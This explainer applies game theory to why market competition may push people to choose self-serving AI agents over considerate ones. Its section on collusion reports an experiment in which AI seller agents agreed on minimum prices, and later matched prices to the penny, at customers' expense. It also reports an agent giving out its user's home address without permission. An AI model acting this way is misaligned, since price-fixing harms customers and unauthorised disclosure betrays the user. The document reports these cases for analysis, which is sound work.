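# The unraveling argument that competition drives out cooperative AI delegates

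## What an AI delegate is and what "unraveling" means

The unraveling argument concerns markets where people and organisations send AI agents to bargain, buy, drive or compete for them. Such an agent can take account of the harm it does to others, or it can ignore that harm and pursue only what its sender wants. The argument holds that each sender does better with an agent that ignores the harm, whatever agents everyone else sends. Senders therefore abandon considerate agents, and everyone, including the senders, ends up worse off than if all of them had kept those agents. The argument draws on economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of its parts are decades older than the AI agents.

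### Principals and delegates

An AI delegate is an AI agent that deals with other parties on behalf of a principal, the economics term for a person or organisation that someone else acts for. An AI agent is a program that can carry out a series of actions by itself, such as sending messages or placing orders. A program that phones a company and argues its user's complaint is a delegate, but a chatbot that only drafts a complaint letter for the user to post is not.

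Meta launched one such program, an agent called Muse, in September 2026. By the company's count, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in the first month and a half. A retired man in Houston, interviewed for NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), had Muse make phone calls for him. He used it to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, saving about $500 a year.

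Lawyers who bargain for a client have long had to decide how far to push. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was consulting law firms about how an AI agent should get the best deal for its client while treating the other side fairly. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, summarised the report for the Swedish business site Realtid. The tasks under consideration range from haggling over goods and settling disputes with customer service to securing a better pay offer. According to a person close to the company, Anthropic has explored having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that would confirm the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow. The company was also considering how often an agent should check back with the user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other AI agents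 without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment.

The comparison with lawyers is imperfect because AI delegates have no settled equivalent of lawyers' professional rules. Those rules limit what lawyers may do out of the loyalty they owe a client, and they bind the opposing lawyer too. *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic's account of an experiment in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, ends by saying that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet. Until they do, how considerate a delegate is depends largely on the firm that builds it and the principal who picks and instructs it.

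### Disposition

Two delegates with the same task and the same skill can still differ in how much weight they give to the interests of other parties. That weight is the delegate's disposition, and the Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for it. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for someone, in money where that is possible. A delegate with disposition λ chooses the action that gives the highest value of

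own principal's payoff + λ × the sum of the other parties' payoffs.

With λ = 0, the delegate is self-serving, meaning that it pursues its principal's gain and ignores everyone else's losses. The name can mislead, since the delegate is loyal to its principal and has no interests of its own in the formula. With λ = 0.5, it counts a dollar lost by someone else as much as fifty cents lost by its principal. With λ = 1, it weighs everyone equally. A cooperative delegate has a λ high enough that it gives up some of its principal's gain to spare others a larger loss.

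In one Project Deal sale, an agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for $75, the buyer's agent pointed to the worn tires and the latch and proposed $55, and they settled on $65. In an invented last step, the buyer's delegate can still insist, after the price is fixed, that the seller repair the latch before handing over the bike. The buyer owns tools and would pay only $10 to avoid the work, while the seller would have to pay a shop $30. For a delegate with λ = 0, insisting is worth 10, so it insists. For a delegate with λ = 0.5, insisting is worth 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, so it does not insist.

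The delegate with λ = 0.5 would still have haggled over the price. A dollar off is worth 1 to the buyer and costs the seller 1, so the delegate values it at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is positive. In general, a delegate gives up a gain of g only if this spares others a loss of more than g/λ, or 2g when λ = 0.5. So a cooperative delegate can still bargain hard. It differs from a self-serving one much more when pushing harder destroys value than when it only moves money from one side to the other.

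Money can sometimes substitute for a considerate disposition. If the price had still been negotiable, the seller could have offered $20 off to avoid the repair, and even a self-serving delegate would have accepted, because $20 is more than $10. Disposition matters most where such side payments are impractical, or where the people who bear the loss are not part of the negotiation.

λ summarises how an AI agent behaves, and no one can read it directly from the agent's internals. But principals do try to set it. One participant in Project Deal wanted to come across as nice to coworkers, and another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic deliberately built this contrast into *Project Swap* (2026), a later trial in which agents traded books for employees in six offices. Colliander reports that half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told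 to make sure everyone else got a book they liked too.

Researchers do not all use the same scale for λ. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) take an agent's own payoff and add λ times the sum of everyone's payoffs, including the agent's own. The agent's payoff then has weight 1 + λ and everyone else's has weight λ, so λ = 1 on their scale equals 0.5 on the scale above.

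### Disloyalty, harm to others and collusion

"Misbehavior" by an AI delegate can mean any of three faults, and the unraveling argument concerns only one of them.

A delegate may fail its own principal. One Muse user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) calls this a problem of control and traces it to two sources. The agent's aims may differ from the principal's, as when a self-driving car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the scenic road. Or the agent may share the principal's aims but lack the competence to achieve them. An agent in Project Deal bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned, apparently because it had too little information, not because it was disloyal.

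A delegate may also harm other people by serving its principal perfectly, as when the buyer's delegate insists on a $30 repair to save its principal $10. Better control does not help, because the principal is already getting what they want. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even in a game between just two agents, each fully competent and sharing its principal's preferences exactly, the principals' joint loss can be arbitrarily large. According to the unraveling argument, competition favours this loyal but harmful delegate.

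Delegates can also collude, which means cooperating with each other at the expense of outsiders. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each aiming to maximise its own profit. In textbook theory, such sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings.

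These sellers cooperated in the everyday sense, but none of them was a cooperative delegate. Each pursued its own profit and agreed because the agreement raised that profit, at customers' expense. The formula for λ describes a considerate delegate only if "the other parties" include everyone the delegate's actions affect, including customers. If a seller's delegate gave weight only to rival sellers, a higher λ would make it more willing to fix prices.

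### A game between two delegates

The remaining terms are easiest to explain with an example from Sourbut and colleagues. Two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a slower road along the beachfront. The autobahn is worth 6 to a passenger and the beachfront 2. If both cars take the same road they slow each other down, which costs each passenger 3 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront. Assume that both cars are loyal, so that each one's payoffs are its passenger's. A payoff table lists every combination of choices, with the first car's payoff before the second's:

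| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If the second car takes the autobahn, the first car's passenger gets 3 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront. If the second car takes the beachfront, the first car's passenger gets 6 on the autobahn and 0 on the beachfront. The autobahn is therefore a dominant choice, meaning it gives the chooser more than any alternative, whatever everyone else does. The same holds for the second car, so two self-serving cars both take the autobahn and each passenger gets 3. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own, because a car that switched to the beachfront alone would reduce its passenger's payoff from 3 to 2.

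The two passengers get a total of 6 in this equilibrium, but they would get 8 if the cars split up. The difference comes from an externality, which is a harm or benefit to someone other than the one who chooses. When a car joins another on the autobahn, its own passenger gains 1 and the other passenger loses 3, but a self-serving car considers only its own passenger's gain.

A car with λ = 0.5 counts its own passenger's payoff in full and the other passenger's at half weight. If the other car is on the autobahn, joining it is worth 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 and taking the beachfront is worth 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, so the car takes the beachfront. It does so for any λ above one third, because joining the autobahn would gain its own passenger 1 and lose the other passenger 3. Huang and colleagues propose that designers work out such thresholds in advance and treat the weight an agent puts on others' welfare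 as a measurable feature.

The unraveling argument is about how passengers choose their cars, before the cars make any choices. Suppose that two cars with λ = 0.5 take turns on the autobahn, so that each passenger averages 4. If one passenger switches to a self-serving car while the other keeps a considerate one, the first gets the autobahn to herself every time and averages 6. The other passenger is left with 2 and can raise that to 3 by switching as well. A self-serving car therefore gives its passenger a higher average whichever car the other passenger has, but when both switch, both get 3 instead of 4. Whether real markets for delegates have payoffs in this order depends on whether the example's assumptions hold there, including the assumption that nobody refuses to share a road with a self-serving car.

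### Four uses of the word

Economists apply "unraveling" to at least four processes.

- **Loss of quality under hidden information.** When buyers cannot tell good products from bad and will pay only for average quality, sellers of the best products withdraw, the average falls, and the next best withdraw too, as in George Akerlof's model of the used-car market.
- **Ever earlier hiring.** Employers who compete for the same candidates make their offers a little before their rivals do, until they are hiring people long before anyone can judge how good those people will be.
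- **Voluntary disclosure.** When sellers can prove their quality, the best one does so to stand out, then the best of those still silent, until buyers take silence as a sign of the worst quality.
- **Backward reasoning from a known last round.** Two players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

In each case, every departure from an arrangement makes the next more attractive, until little or nothing of the arrangement is left. The arrangement is not always worth keeping. In the case of disclosure, it is secrecy, and buyers usually gain when it ends.

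Hidden information is directly relevant to delegates because the other party often cannot tell a considerate delegate from a self-serving one that acts politely. Disclosure might help. If delegates could prove their dispositions, considerate ones would have a reason to do so, and those that offered no proof would look suspect. Early hiring is a parallel case because employers there see what is happening and dislike the result, but none can stop it alone. Backward reasoning applies most narrowly. It concerns a pair of delegates that will meet a known number of times, whereas the claim about the market concerns which delegates principals choose in the first place.

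The two-car example does not quite fit the common pattern, because the first departure makes the second less attractive. A passenger gains 2 by switching to a self-serving car while the other passenger still has a considerate one, but only 1 once the other has switched. The second passenger switches anyway, because the self-serving car is the better choice whatever the other passenger does. Where one choice is dominant in this way, early departures have no special importance, since no chain reaction is needed. Unraveling needs a chain reaction when a considerate delegate is the better choice for its principal as long as most other delegates are considerate too. A few early departures can then set off the rest, but if they never happen, considerate delegates can last.

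## The argument, premise by premise

The unraveling argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Principals can choose their delegate's disposition, and they choose by their own payoff.
2. A more self-serving delegate gives its principal a higher payoff, whatever delegates the others choose.
3. Other parties do not treat a principal differently because of that choice.
4. Most of the harm that a self-serving delegate does falls on people other than its principal.
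5. Suppliers offer the delegates that principals want, and no rule stops them.

Conclusion: every principal chooses a self-serving delegate, and all of them are worse off than if none had.

Premise 2 covers every mix of delegates that the others might send. It leaves out how they might react to learning about the choice, such as by refusing to deal or bargaining harder. Premise 3 sets those reactions aside.

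### An example with ten principals

Ten principals each send a delegate into the same market. If all ten delegates are cooperative, each principal gets a payoff of 10. A self-serving delegate adds 3 to its own principal's payoff and takes 1 from each of the other nine. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small case of this kind, in which an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes. Its user could then decide later and cancel the rest, but other diners would find fewer tables.

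| Number of self-serving delegates | Payoff with a self-serving delegate | Payoff with a cooperative delegate | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 13 | 9 | 94 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 88 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 70 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 46 |
| 10 | 4 | – | 40 |

The first principal to switch raises their payoff from 10 to 13, the next from 9 to 12, and the last from 1 to 4. Each switch gains the switcher 3 but lowers the others' combined payoff by 9, so the total falls by 6. When all ten have switched, each gets 4. Nobody can improve on this alone, since a principal who went back to a cooperative delegate would get 1.

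The same reasoning works for any number of principals, N. Let g be what a self-serving delegate adds for its principal, and h what it costs each of the others. Switching pays if g > 0. If everyone switches, each principal gains g once and loses h to each of the N − 1 others, so all are worse off if

g < (N − 1)h.

In the example, the gain of 3 from switching is less than the total harm to others of 9 × 1. If everyone switched with the same g and h but only four principals, gains and losses would cancel. With three, everyone would rise from 10 to 11. Premise 4 therefore requires the total harm to others to be larger than the switcher's gain.

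The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this point with cattle on a shared pasture, an example the ecologist Garrett Hardin had made famous. In *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), ten bulls weigh 1,000 pounds each, and adding an eleventh brings them all down to 900. The herdsman who adds it has two 900-pound bulls instead of one 1,000-pound bull, a gain of 800 pounds, while the other nine bulls lose 900 pounds in total. If the bulls had shrunk only to 920 pounds, the herdsman would have gained 840 pounds and the others would have lost 720, so the extra bull would have increased the herd's total weight. Dawes contrasts the pasture with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who serve their customers well by pursuing their own interests. A delegate that finds its principal a better supplier is closer to Smith's case than to the shared pasture.

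Dawes also gives a general definition of a social dilemma that does not require g and h to be constant. Write D(m) for the payoff of someone who defects while m others cooperate, and C(m) for the payoff of someone who cooperates when m people cooperate, including that person. A group faces a social dilemma if D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, and D(0) < C(N). Each person gets a higher payoff by defecting, however many others cooperate, yet everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. For the ten principals, D(m) is m + 4 and C(m + 1) is m + 1, so the difference is always 3, and D(0) = 4 is less than C(10) = 10. The definition only compares payoffs of the same person, which helps when different people's payoffs have no common measure, as when driving is convenient for one person but pollutes another's air.

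The ten principals can each get more than 4 without all of them cooperating. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling used k for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating even if nobody else does. Here k is 5, because five principals who keep cooperative delegates get 5 each, while four would get only 4 each. The five who stay outside get 9 each. Each of the five cooperators could still gain 3 by leaving, so they need some way to hold one another to the agreement.

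### Where the premises can fail

Premise 1 makes claims about both what principals can do and what they want. Suppliers limit what principals can do. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, note that the major developers differ in how much they let customers change. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains rules that neither developers nor users can override. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets "hard constraints" but lets customers adjust other behaviour. Google lets developers loosen its filters for harassment, hate speech, and sexual or dangerous content, but always blocks some core harms. Limits like Google's still allow plenty of ruthless haggling, and the Project Deal participant who told an agent to lowball was acting within limits of this kind.

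Principals may not want only the highest payoff, since people do not always take the choice that pays them most. In 1977 Dawes and two colleagues put people into groups of eight and had them choose once, for real money. Each person earned $8 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others did. If all cooperated, each got $2.50, and if all defected, nobody got anything. If people had chosen by payoff alone, nobody would have cooperated, but 31% of choices were cooperative in groups that could not communicate, and 72% in groups that could. Someone who picks an AI agent from a menu can seldom talk to everyone it will affect, so the 31% is probably the closer comparison. Dawes explains such results by separating payoffs from utilities, meaning everything that moves a person to choose, including conscience and concern for others. The ten principals could face the payoffs in the table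 and still keep cooperative delegates, if enough of them minded taking 1 from each of the nine others more than they valued gaining 3 themselves.

Premise 2 is a stronger claim than some statements of the worry require. *Cooperation* (Hughes, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of a long report on the ethics of AI assistants, describes situations where each assistant can get something extra for its user by defecting while the others cooperate. That gives the first principal a reason to switch to a self-serving delegate, but it doesn't establish that the tenth would still gain by switching after the other nine have. If two self-serving delegates tend to deadlock, so that neither principal gets a deal, the tenth may do better with a considerate delegate that gives way. Some principals would then keep cooperative delegates, though they might do worse than everyone else.

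Premise 3 fails if switching to a self-serving delegate loses a principal enough goodwill. Suppose each of the other nine principals can see who has switched and withholds business worth 0.4 to the one who did. The first to switch then gains 3 but loses 3.6, leaving it 0.6 worse off than if it had not switched. This requires the others to recognise a self-serving delegate and be willing to withhold business from its principal.

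Different evidence bears on each premise:

| Premise | What would count against it | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Principals choose dispositions by their own payoff | People knowingly choose delegates that cost them something | Do people choose self-serving machines?; Partial unraveling among conditional cooperators |
| 2. Self-serving delegates pay more, whatever others choose | Cooperative delegates earn as much, or earn more against some opponents | Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game or chicken; Do self-serving AI delegates earn more? |
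| 3. Others do not react to the choice | Others can see dispositions and deal differently with them | How other parties respond to the delegate one chooses; Hidden dispositions and the market for lemons |
| 4. Most of the harm falls on others | Principals bear much of the harm themselves, or the harm is smaller than the gain | Contests in which better delegates only shift rank; Group size and principals who bear the harm of their own agents |
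| 5. Suppliers follow demand and no rule stops them | Suppliers hold back, or a common rule binds them | Race-to-the-bottom models and selection among suppliers; Hiring markets that moved ever earlier |

### Dominance and chain reactions

If premise 2 is true, there is no chain reaction, just as with the two cars. All ten principals switch at once, so the market never has to pass through the middle rows of the payoff table. In practice, the switch could still take years because contracts end on different dates and some principals hear about the better option later than others. A slow decline in cooperative delegates would therefore not be evidence of a chain reaction.

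Schelling gives an example with a real chain, in which people sit in a row and each needs 100 watts to read by. Each has a 60-watt lamp, and a neighbour's lamp counts for half as much as their own. Someone between two lit lamps has 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 watts and can read. The people at the ends have only one neighbour and 90 watts, so they turn their lamps off. The people next to them then have 90 watts and do the same, and "the whole thing unravels". If the same people sit in a circle, everyone has two neighbours and all the lamps can stay on.

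The row unravels because a lamp becomes less useful to its owner as the neighbours' lamps go out, and because the people at the ends start out worse placed. In the circle, where everyone is placed alike, nobody has a reason to go first. If neighbours' lamps made no difference, the people at the ends could put theirs out without affecting anyone else. Likewise, cooperation among delegates unravels in the strict sense only if switching to a self-serving delegate becomes more attractive as other principals switch. Something must also start the process, usually a difference between principals, such as how many self-serving delegates each will tolerate before switching.

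A small change to the ten-principal example produces such a process. Suppose that cooperative delegates spare one another some checks, so that a principal with a cooperative delegate gets an extra 0.5 for every other cooperative delegate in the market. The first principal to switch still gains 3 but gives up 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, a net loss of 1.5. Once three principals have self-serving delegates, another breaks even by switching. Once four do, switching gains 0.5, and the gain grows with each further switch. Ten identical principals who all start with cooperative delegates would therefore keep them, but if four switched for any reason, the other six would switch too.

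The difference affects how the outcome can be prevented. In Schelling's row, giving each of the two people at the ends a 70-watt lamp would bring them to exactly 100 watts and keep all the other lamps lit. But where self-serving delegates are the dominant choice, persuading two of ten principals to keep cooperative ones doesn't change the best choice for the other eight.

In Ao and Wu's formal model, considerate AI disappears gradually even though premises 2 and 3 are both false. Pairs of strangers play a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if neither exploits than if both do. Each person acts through either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if they expect the other side to do the same. Players can see which AI the other person uses but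 not which kind of person they are.

In Ao and Wu's numerical example, mutual cooperation gives each side 3 and mutual defection gives each side 1. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. A conditional cooperator also gets satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation. Without the moral AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half the population, because below that share the risk of exploitation is too great. With the moral AI, a share above one sixth is enough. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows that cooperation is safe, so the constraint benefits the people who choose it.

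Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and use it to exploit moral ones. This earns them more money, and the model assumes that types of people who earn more become more common over time. Under Ao and Wu's formula, when conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, 70% of them use the moral AI, or 28% of everyone. When they fall to 20% of the population, only 20% of them use it, or 4% of everyone. When they fall to one sixth, nobody uses it and every encounter ends in mutual defection.

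The conclusion can therefore hold without two of the premises, but only if a new one is added. Ao and Wu offer no evidence on how quickly financial success changes people's preferences. If this takes generations, the decline would be far slower than any change in the market for AI. They also find that allowing people to refuse to deal with users of unconstrained AI can stop the decline, but will not necessarily do so.

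### Competition among suppliers

Selection can also favour self-serving delegates without anyone weighing their payoffs. Hammond and colleagues compare it to evolution: developers, consumers and regulators decide which AI models spread, and the models' dispositions spread with them. They think it plausible that competition would favour traits such as selfishness, deception and aggression, as it may have done in human evolution. The pressure is stronger where people keep the agents that do best relative to others. In the ten-principal example, the first self-serving delegate puts its principal 4 ahead of the rest, because its principal gains 3 and each of the others loses 1. A delegate that gained nothing for its principal but lowered every other principal's payoff by 1 would still put its principal 1 ahead.

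Selection for success did not always erode cooperation in a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which Hammond and colleagues describe. Populations of AI agents played a repeated game in which each agent had an incentive to keep resources for itself, and later generations could inherit the strategies that had succeeded. Agents based on Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. Those based on GPT-4 began at around 70% and declined, and those based on Gemini were often below 60%. But each population contained only one model, so no cooperative agent had to compete with a self-serving one from another supplier, which is the situation that matters for premise 5.

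People who try to influence what AI companies build meet the unraveling argument as an objection to their work. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, maintain that it matters a great deal how honest, obedient or cooperative AI systems are. They then consider what they call the core counterargument, that competition and users' instructions will wash out whatever developers decide now. They accept that these forces narrow the range of possible AI characters considerably, and give several reasons why some choice remains:

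- There will probably be only a handful of leading companies, and today's companies succeed with noticeably different models.
- Some considerate behaviour costs users almost nothing, especially in rare situations such as a constitutional crisis, so they have little reason to change supplier over it.
- Public expectations depend on the AI that people have already met. Users might come to be horrified by an AI that helps with unethical acts, or might come to see AI as a mere tool, and either attitude could last.
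- Governments will make demands about how powerful AI behaves, and companies could work out acceptable terms with them in advance.

The point about small losses is convincing for rare events but much less so for bargaining, where a cooperative delegate gives something up in one deal after another and its principal may notice. However, premise 2 is doubtful if expectations can settle in more than one way, because the best delegate for a principal then depends on what others have come to accept.

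Davidson and MacAskill ask more of companies in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2026. They want AI to have "proactive prosocial drives", tendencies to help people other than the user even when this is slightly worse for the user. One of their human examples is a contractor on a government procurement project who points out a safety flaw in the design that could affect the public. As a delegate, an AI with these drives has a λ somewhat above zero. They conclude that the leading companies should uphold this norm even under competitive pressure to make AI follow instructions as fully as possible.

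Owen Cotton-Barratt, who leaned towards agreeing that society would benefit, raised the problem of competition in a comment on *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*. He argued that if buyers prefer AI without such drives, a company that adds them imposes its values on its customers and may lose them to other providers. Davidson replied the next day that the essay's "should" referred to the norms society ought to set. He agreed that giving competing companies the right incentives was tricky, and that it could be a bad idea for one company to act alone.

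The number of customers that a supplier of cooperative delegates would lose depends on how g compares with the trouble of switching providers. In the ten-principal example, nobody would leave if that trouble exceeded 3. Cotton-Barratt suggested three ways to change the incentives for everyone at once: influencing consumer preferences, requiring prosocial drives by law, or taxing AI systems at rates that depend on how prosocial they are. A tax of more than 3 on each self-serving delegate would make the cooperative one the better choice for all ten principals, if the tax authority could tell the two apart.

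## Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game or chicken

If premise 2 is true and a self-serving delegate always does better for its principal, the choice of delegate is a prisoner's dilemma. The game is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would get shorter sentences if both kept silent than if both informed. Two similar games can end better. In an assurance game, a cooperative delegate is the better choice if enough other principals have one. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In this game, a self-serving delegate is the better choice while most others are cooperative, and a cooperative one is better once most others are self-serving.

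Small changes to a task can turn one game into another. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007) describes two men in a rowboat with a hot dinner waiting across the lake. If each has his own pair of oars, each will row whether or not the other does. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they are in an assurance game, because a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, so rowing makes sense only if the other rows too. If each has his own pair of oars again, but there is no dinner and both are very tired, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would like to get across but each would rather not row, whatever the other does.

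### Schelling's two lines

Schelling identifies which game a group is playing by plotting one person's payoff against the number of other people who cooperate. One line shows the payoff from cooperating, and the other shows the payoff from not cooperating. For any number of cooperators, the higher line marks the person's better choice. In the simplest version, everyone has the same payoffs, which depend on how many others cooperate but not on who they are.

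Let m be the number of the other nine principals who have cooperative delegates. In the original example, a cooperative delegate gives its principal a payoff of m + 1, and a self-serving one gives m + 4. The table compares these payoffs with two alternatives, and bold type marks the better choice.

| Others with cooperative delegates (m) | Dilemma: cooperative / self-serving | Assurance game: cooperative / self-serving | Chicken: cooperative / self-serving |
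|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / **4** | 0 / **4** | **3.5** / 0 |
| 3 | 4 / **7** | 6 / **7** | **6.5** / 6 |
| 4 | 5 / **8** | 8 / 8 | 7.5 / **8** |
| 5 | 6 / **9** | **10** / 9 | 8.5 / **10** |
| 9 | 10 / **13** | **18** / 13 | 12.5 / **18** |

The dilemma's two lines are parallel, so the market ends with ten self-serving delegates wherever it starts.

The assurance game keeps the self-serving line at m + 4 but changes the cooperative line to 2m. If all ten principals have cooperative delegates, each gets 18 and would get 13 by switching. If all have self-serving delegates, each gets 4 and would get 0 by switching. Both extremes are therefore equilibria. The tipping point between them is m = 4, where either type of delegate brings 8. Because m excludes the principal who is choosing, five cooperative delegates are enough for cooperation to spread. Each of those five principals sees four others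 with cooperative delegates and gains nothing by switching, while each of the remaining five sees five and gains 1 by switching to a cooperative delegate. With only four cooperative delegates, each of their principals sees three others and gains 1 by switching to a self-serving delegate.

Premise 2 is false in this game, but a market that starts below the tipping point can still end up where the unraveling argument predicts. Four principals could agree to keep cooperative delegates and get 6 each instead of 4, but any of them could then get 7 by breaking the agreement. Schelling sees an element of the prisoner's dilemma in this. The situation changes once a fifth principal joins, because the others then want to join too.

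In chicken, a principal gets m + 3.5 from a cooperative delegate and 2m from a self-serving one, where m is the number of other cooperative delegates. The market settles when four of the ten principals use cooperative delegates. Those four each face three other cooperative delegates and get 6.5, and would get 6 if they switched. The other six each face four and get 8, and would get 7.5 if they switched. Unraveling therefore stops partway, although all ten principals get less than the 12.5 they would each get if every delegate were cooperative.

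This kind of equilibrium is hard to improve. If two of the six switch to cooperative delegates together, they get 8.5 each instead of 8. But once there are six cooperative delegates, any of their principals can get 10 by switching away, and such switches bring the number back to four. Schelling notes that defections by existing cooperators can offset what new cooperators contribute.

The lines cross in both the assurance game and chicken, but the games differ in which line is steeper. In the assurance game, an additional cooperative delegate in the market helps principals with cooperative delegates more than it helps those with self-serving ones, and the crossing is a tipping point. In chicken, it helps principals with self-serving delegates more, and the market settles at the crossing. Curved lines can cross twice, as in Schelling's example of spraying insecticide, which is useless if no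 neighbour sprays, worthwhile if a moderate number do, and unnecessary if nearly everyone does. Delegates that report fraudulent sellers to a shared list might have payoffs like these. The market could then be stable with no reports, or with most delegates reporting and a few relying on the rest.

The number of principals can also change the game. With the assurance payoffs but only four principals, m cannot exceed 3, so it never reaches the tipping point. A self-serving delegate therefore always gives its principal a higher payoff, even though each principal would get 6 if all four delegates were cooperative and only 4 if all were self-serving. For this reason, Schelling describes the dilemma with many players as a "truncated dual equilibrium", a game with two equilibria that has too few people to reach the better one. Adding people helps only where payoffs depend on the number of cooperators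 rather than their share of the group.

### Which tasks produce which game

A dilemma arises easily when one side can take a resource if the other is considerate. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives a parking example in his slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*. A car waiting for a parking spot is blocking a car behind it. If the front car stays put, it gets 3 and the car behind gets 0. If the front car moves aside, the car behind can either drive past, which gives the front car 4 and itself 1, or steal the spot, which gives the front car 0 and itself 3.

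Suppose cooperative cars always move aside and never steal, self-serving cars do the reverse, and every car is in front half the time. Against a cooperative car, another cooperative car averages 2.5 and a self-serving one averages 3. Against a self-serving car, a cooperative car averages 0 and another self-serving one averages 1.5. A passenger is better off with a self-serving car whichever kind the other car is, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

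Haggling is a game of chicken if two self-serving delegates usually fail to agree. In the folding-bike sale, the agents settled on $65. Suppose the seller would have accepted $45 and the buyer would have paid $85, so each gained $20. A self-serving delegate holds out for a better price at the risk of losing the deal, while a cooperative one gives way sooner. Say that when they meet, the self-serving delegate gains $30 for its principal and the cooperative one gains $10. Two self-serving delegates either settle on $65 or reach deadlock and gain nothing. If they settle more than half the time, each averages more than $10, and a self-serving delegate is better against either kind of opponent. If they settle less than half the time, a principal facing a self-serving delegate does better with a cooperative one, which gains $10.

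Some gains need two cooperative sides. If both delegates disclose what their principals care about, they may find that the buyer wants the seller's spare lock and the seller wants the bike gone by Friday. A delegate that discloses alone may only show the other how far to push. Suppose that two cooperative delegates find extras of this kind, with the same value for each principal. If that value is more than $10, a cooperative delegate does better against another cooperative one than a self-serving delegate would. The game then depends on two quantities:

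| | Two self-serving delegates settle more than half the time | Two self-serving delegates settle less than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Extras worth less than $10 each** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **Extras worth more than $10 each** | Assurance game | Cooperative delegate always better |

The men with two pairs of oars and a dinner ahead of them are playing the game in the last cell, which Skyrms calls "Prisoner's Delight". The table also applies to a larger market. If ten delegates each deal once with every other delegate, each one's total payoffs form two straight lines like Schelling's, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

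### Why an assurance game can still end badly

Amartya Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), an article about how much people should save for the future, gave the assurance game its name. It contrasted the game with the isolation paradox, a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the isolation paradox, each person would break a voluntary agreement to save more, so the agreement needs enforcement. In the assurance game, each person is willing to save more if the others do, and needs only to be confident that they will.

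Players in an assurance game can find it hard to be confident that others will cooperate. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but who run off when a hare comes within reach. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gives two hunters a payoff of 4 each if both hunt the stag, while a hunter who hunts it alone gets 0. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. Both would rather share a stag, but a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects only 2 from hunting the stag, and so chases the hare.

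Game theorists call hunting hare risk-dominant. In a symmetric two-player game with two equilibria, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher expected payoff against someone equally likely to choose either way. To prefer the stag here, a hunter must believe the other is more than 75% likely to stay. Skyrms agrees with David Hume that this is harder for larger groups. If ten hunters must all stay at their posts and each decides independently, every hunter must be about 97% sure of each of the others. With a thousand hunters, the figure is 99.97%.

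The ten principals in the assurance game need less trust, because a cooperative delegate is the better choice when more than four others have one. A principal who thinks each of the others is 50% likely to have a cooperative delegate expects 4.5 of them to have one, so a cooperative delegate earns its principal an average of 9 and a self-serving one 8.5. At 40%, the averages are 7.2 and 7.6. A little pessimism is therefore enough to make all ten choose self-serving delegates and get 4 each instead of 18, even though nobody wants to exploit anyone.

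Experience does not necessarily correct this. Skyrms describes models in which more successful strategies spread through a population, but a population of hare hunters keeps hunting hare. If individuals sometimes switch strategies at random, the population can move in either direction, but when such switches are rare it spends almost all its time hunting hare. Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle found that stag hunting has better prospects when individuals can also learn whom to deal with. If they change partners faster than strategies, the stag hunters find one another and prosper, and hare hunters gradually imitate them.

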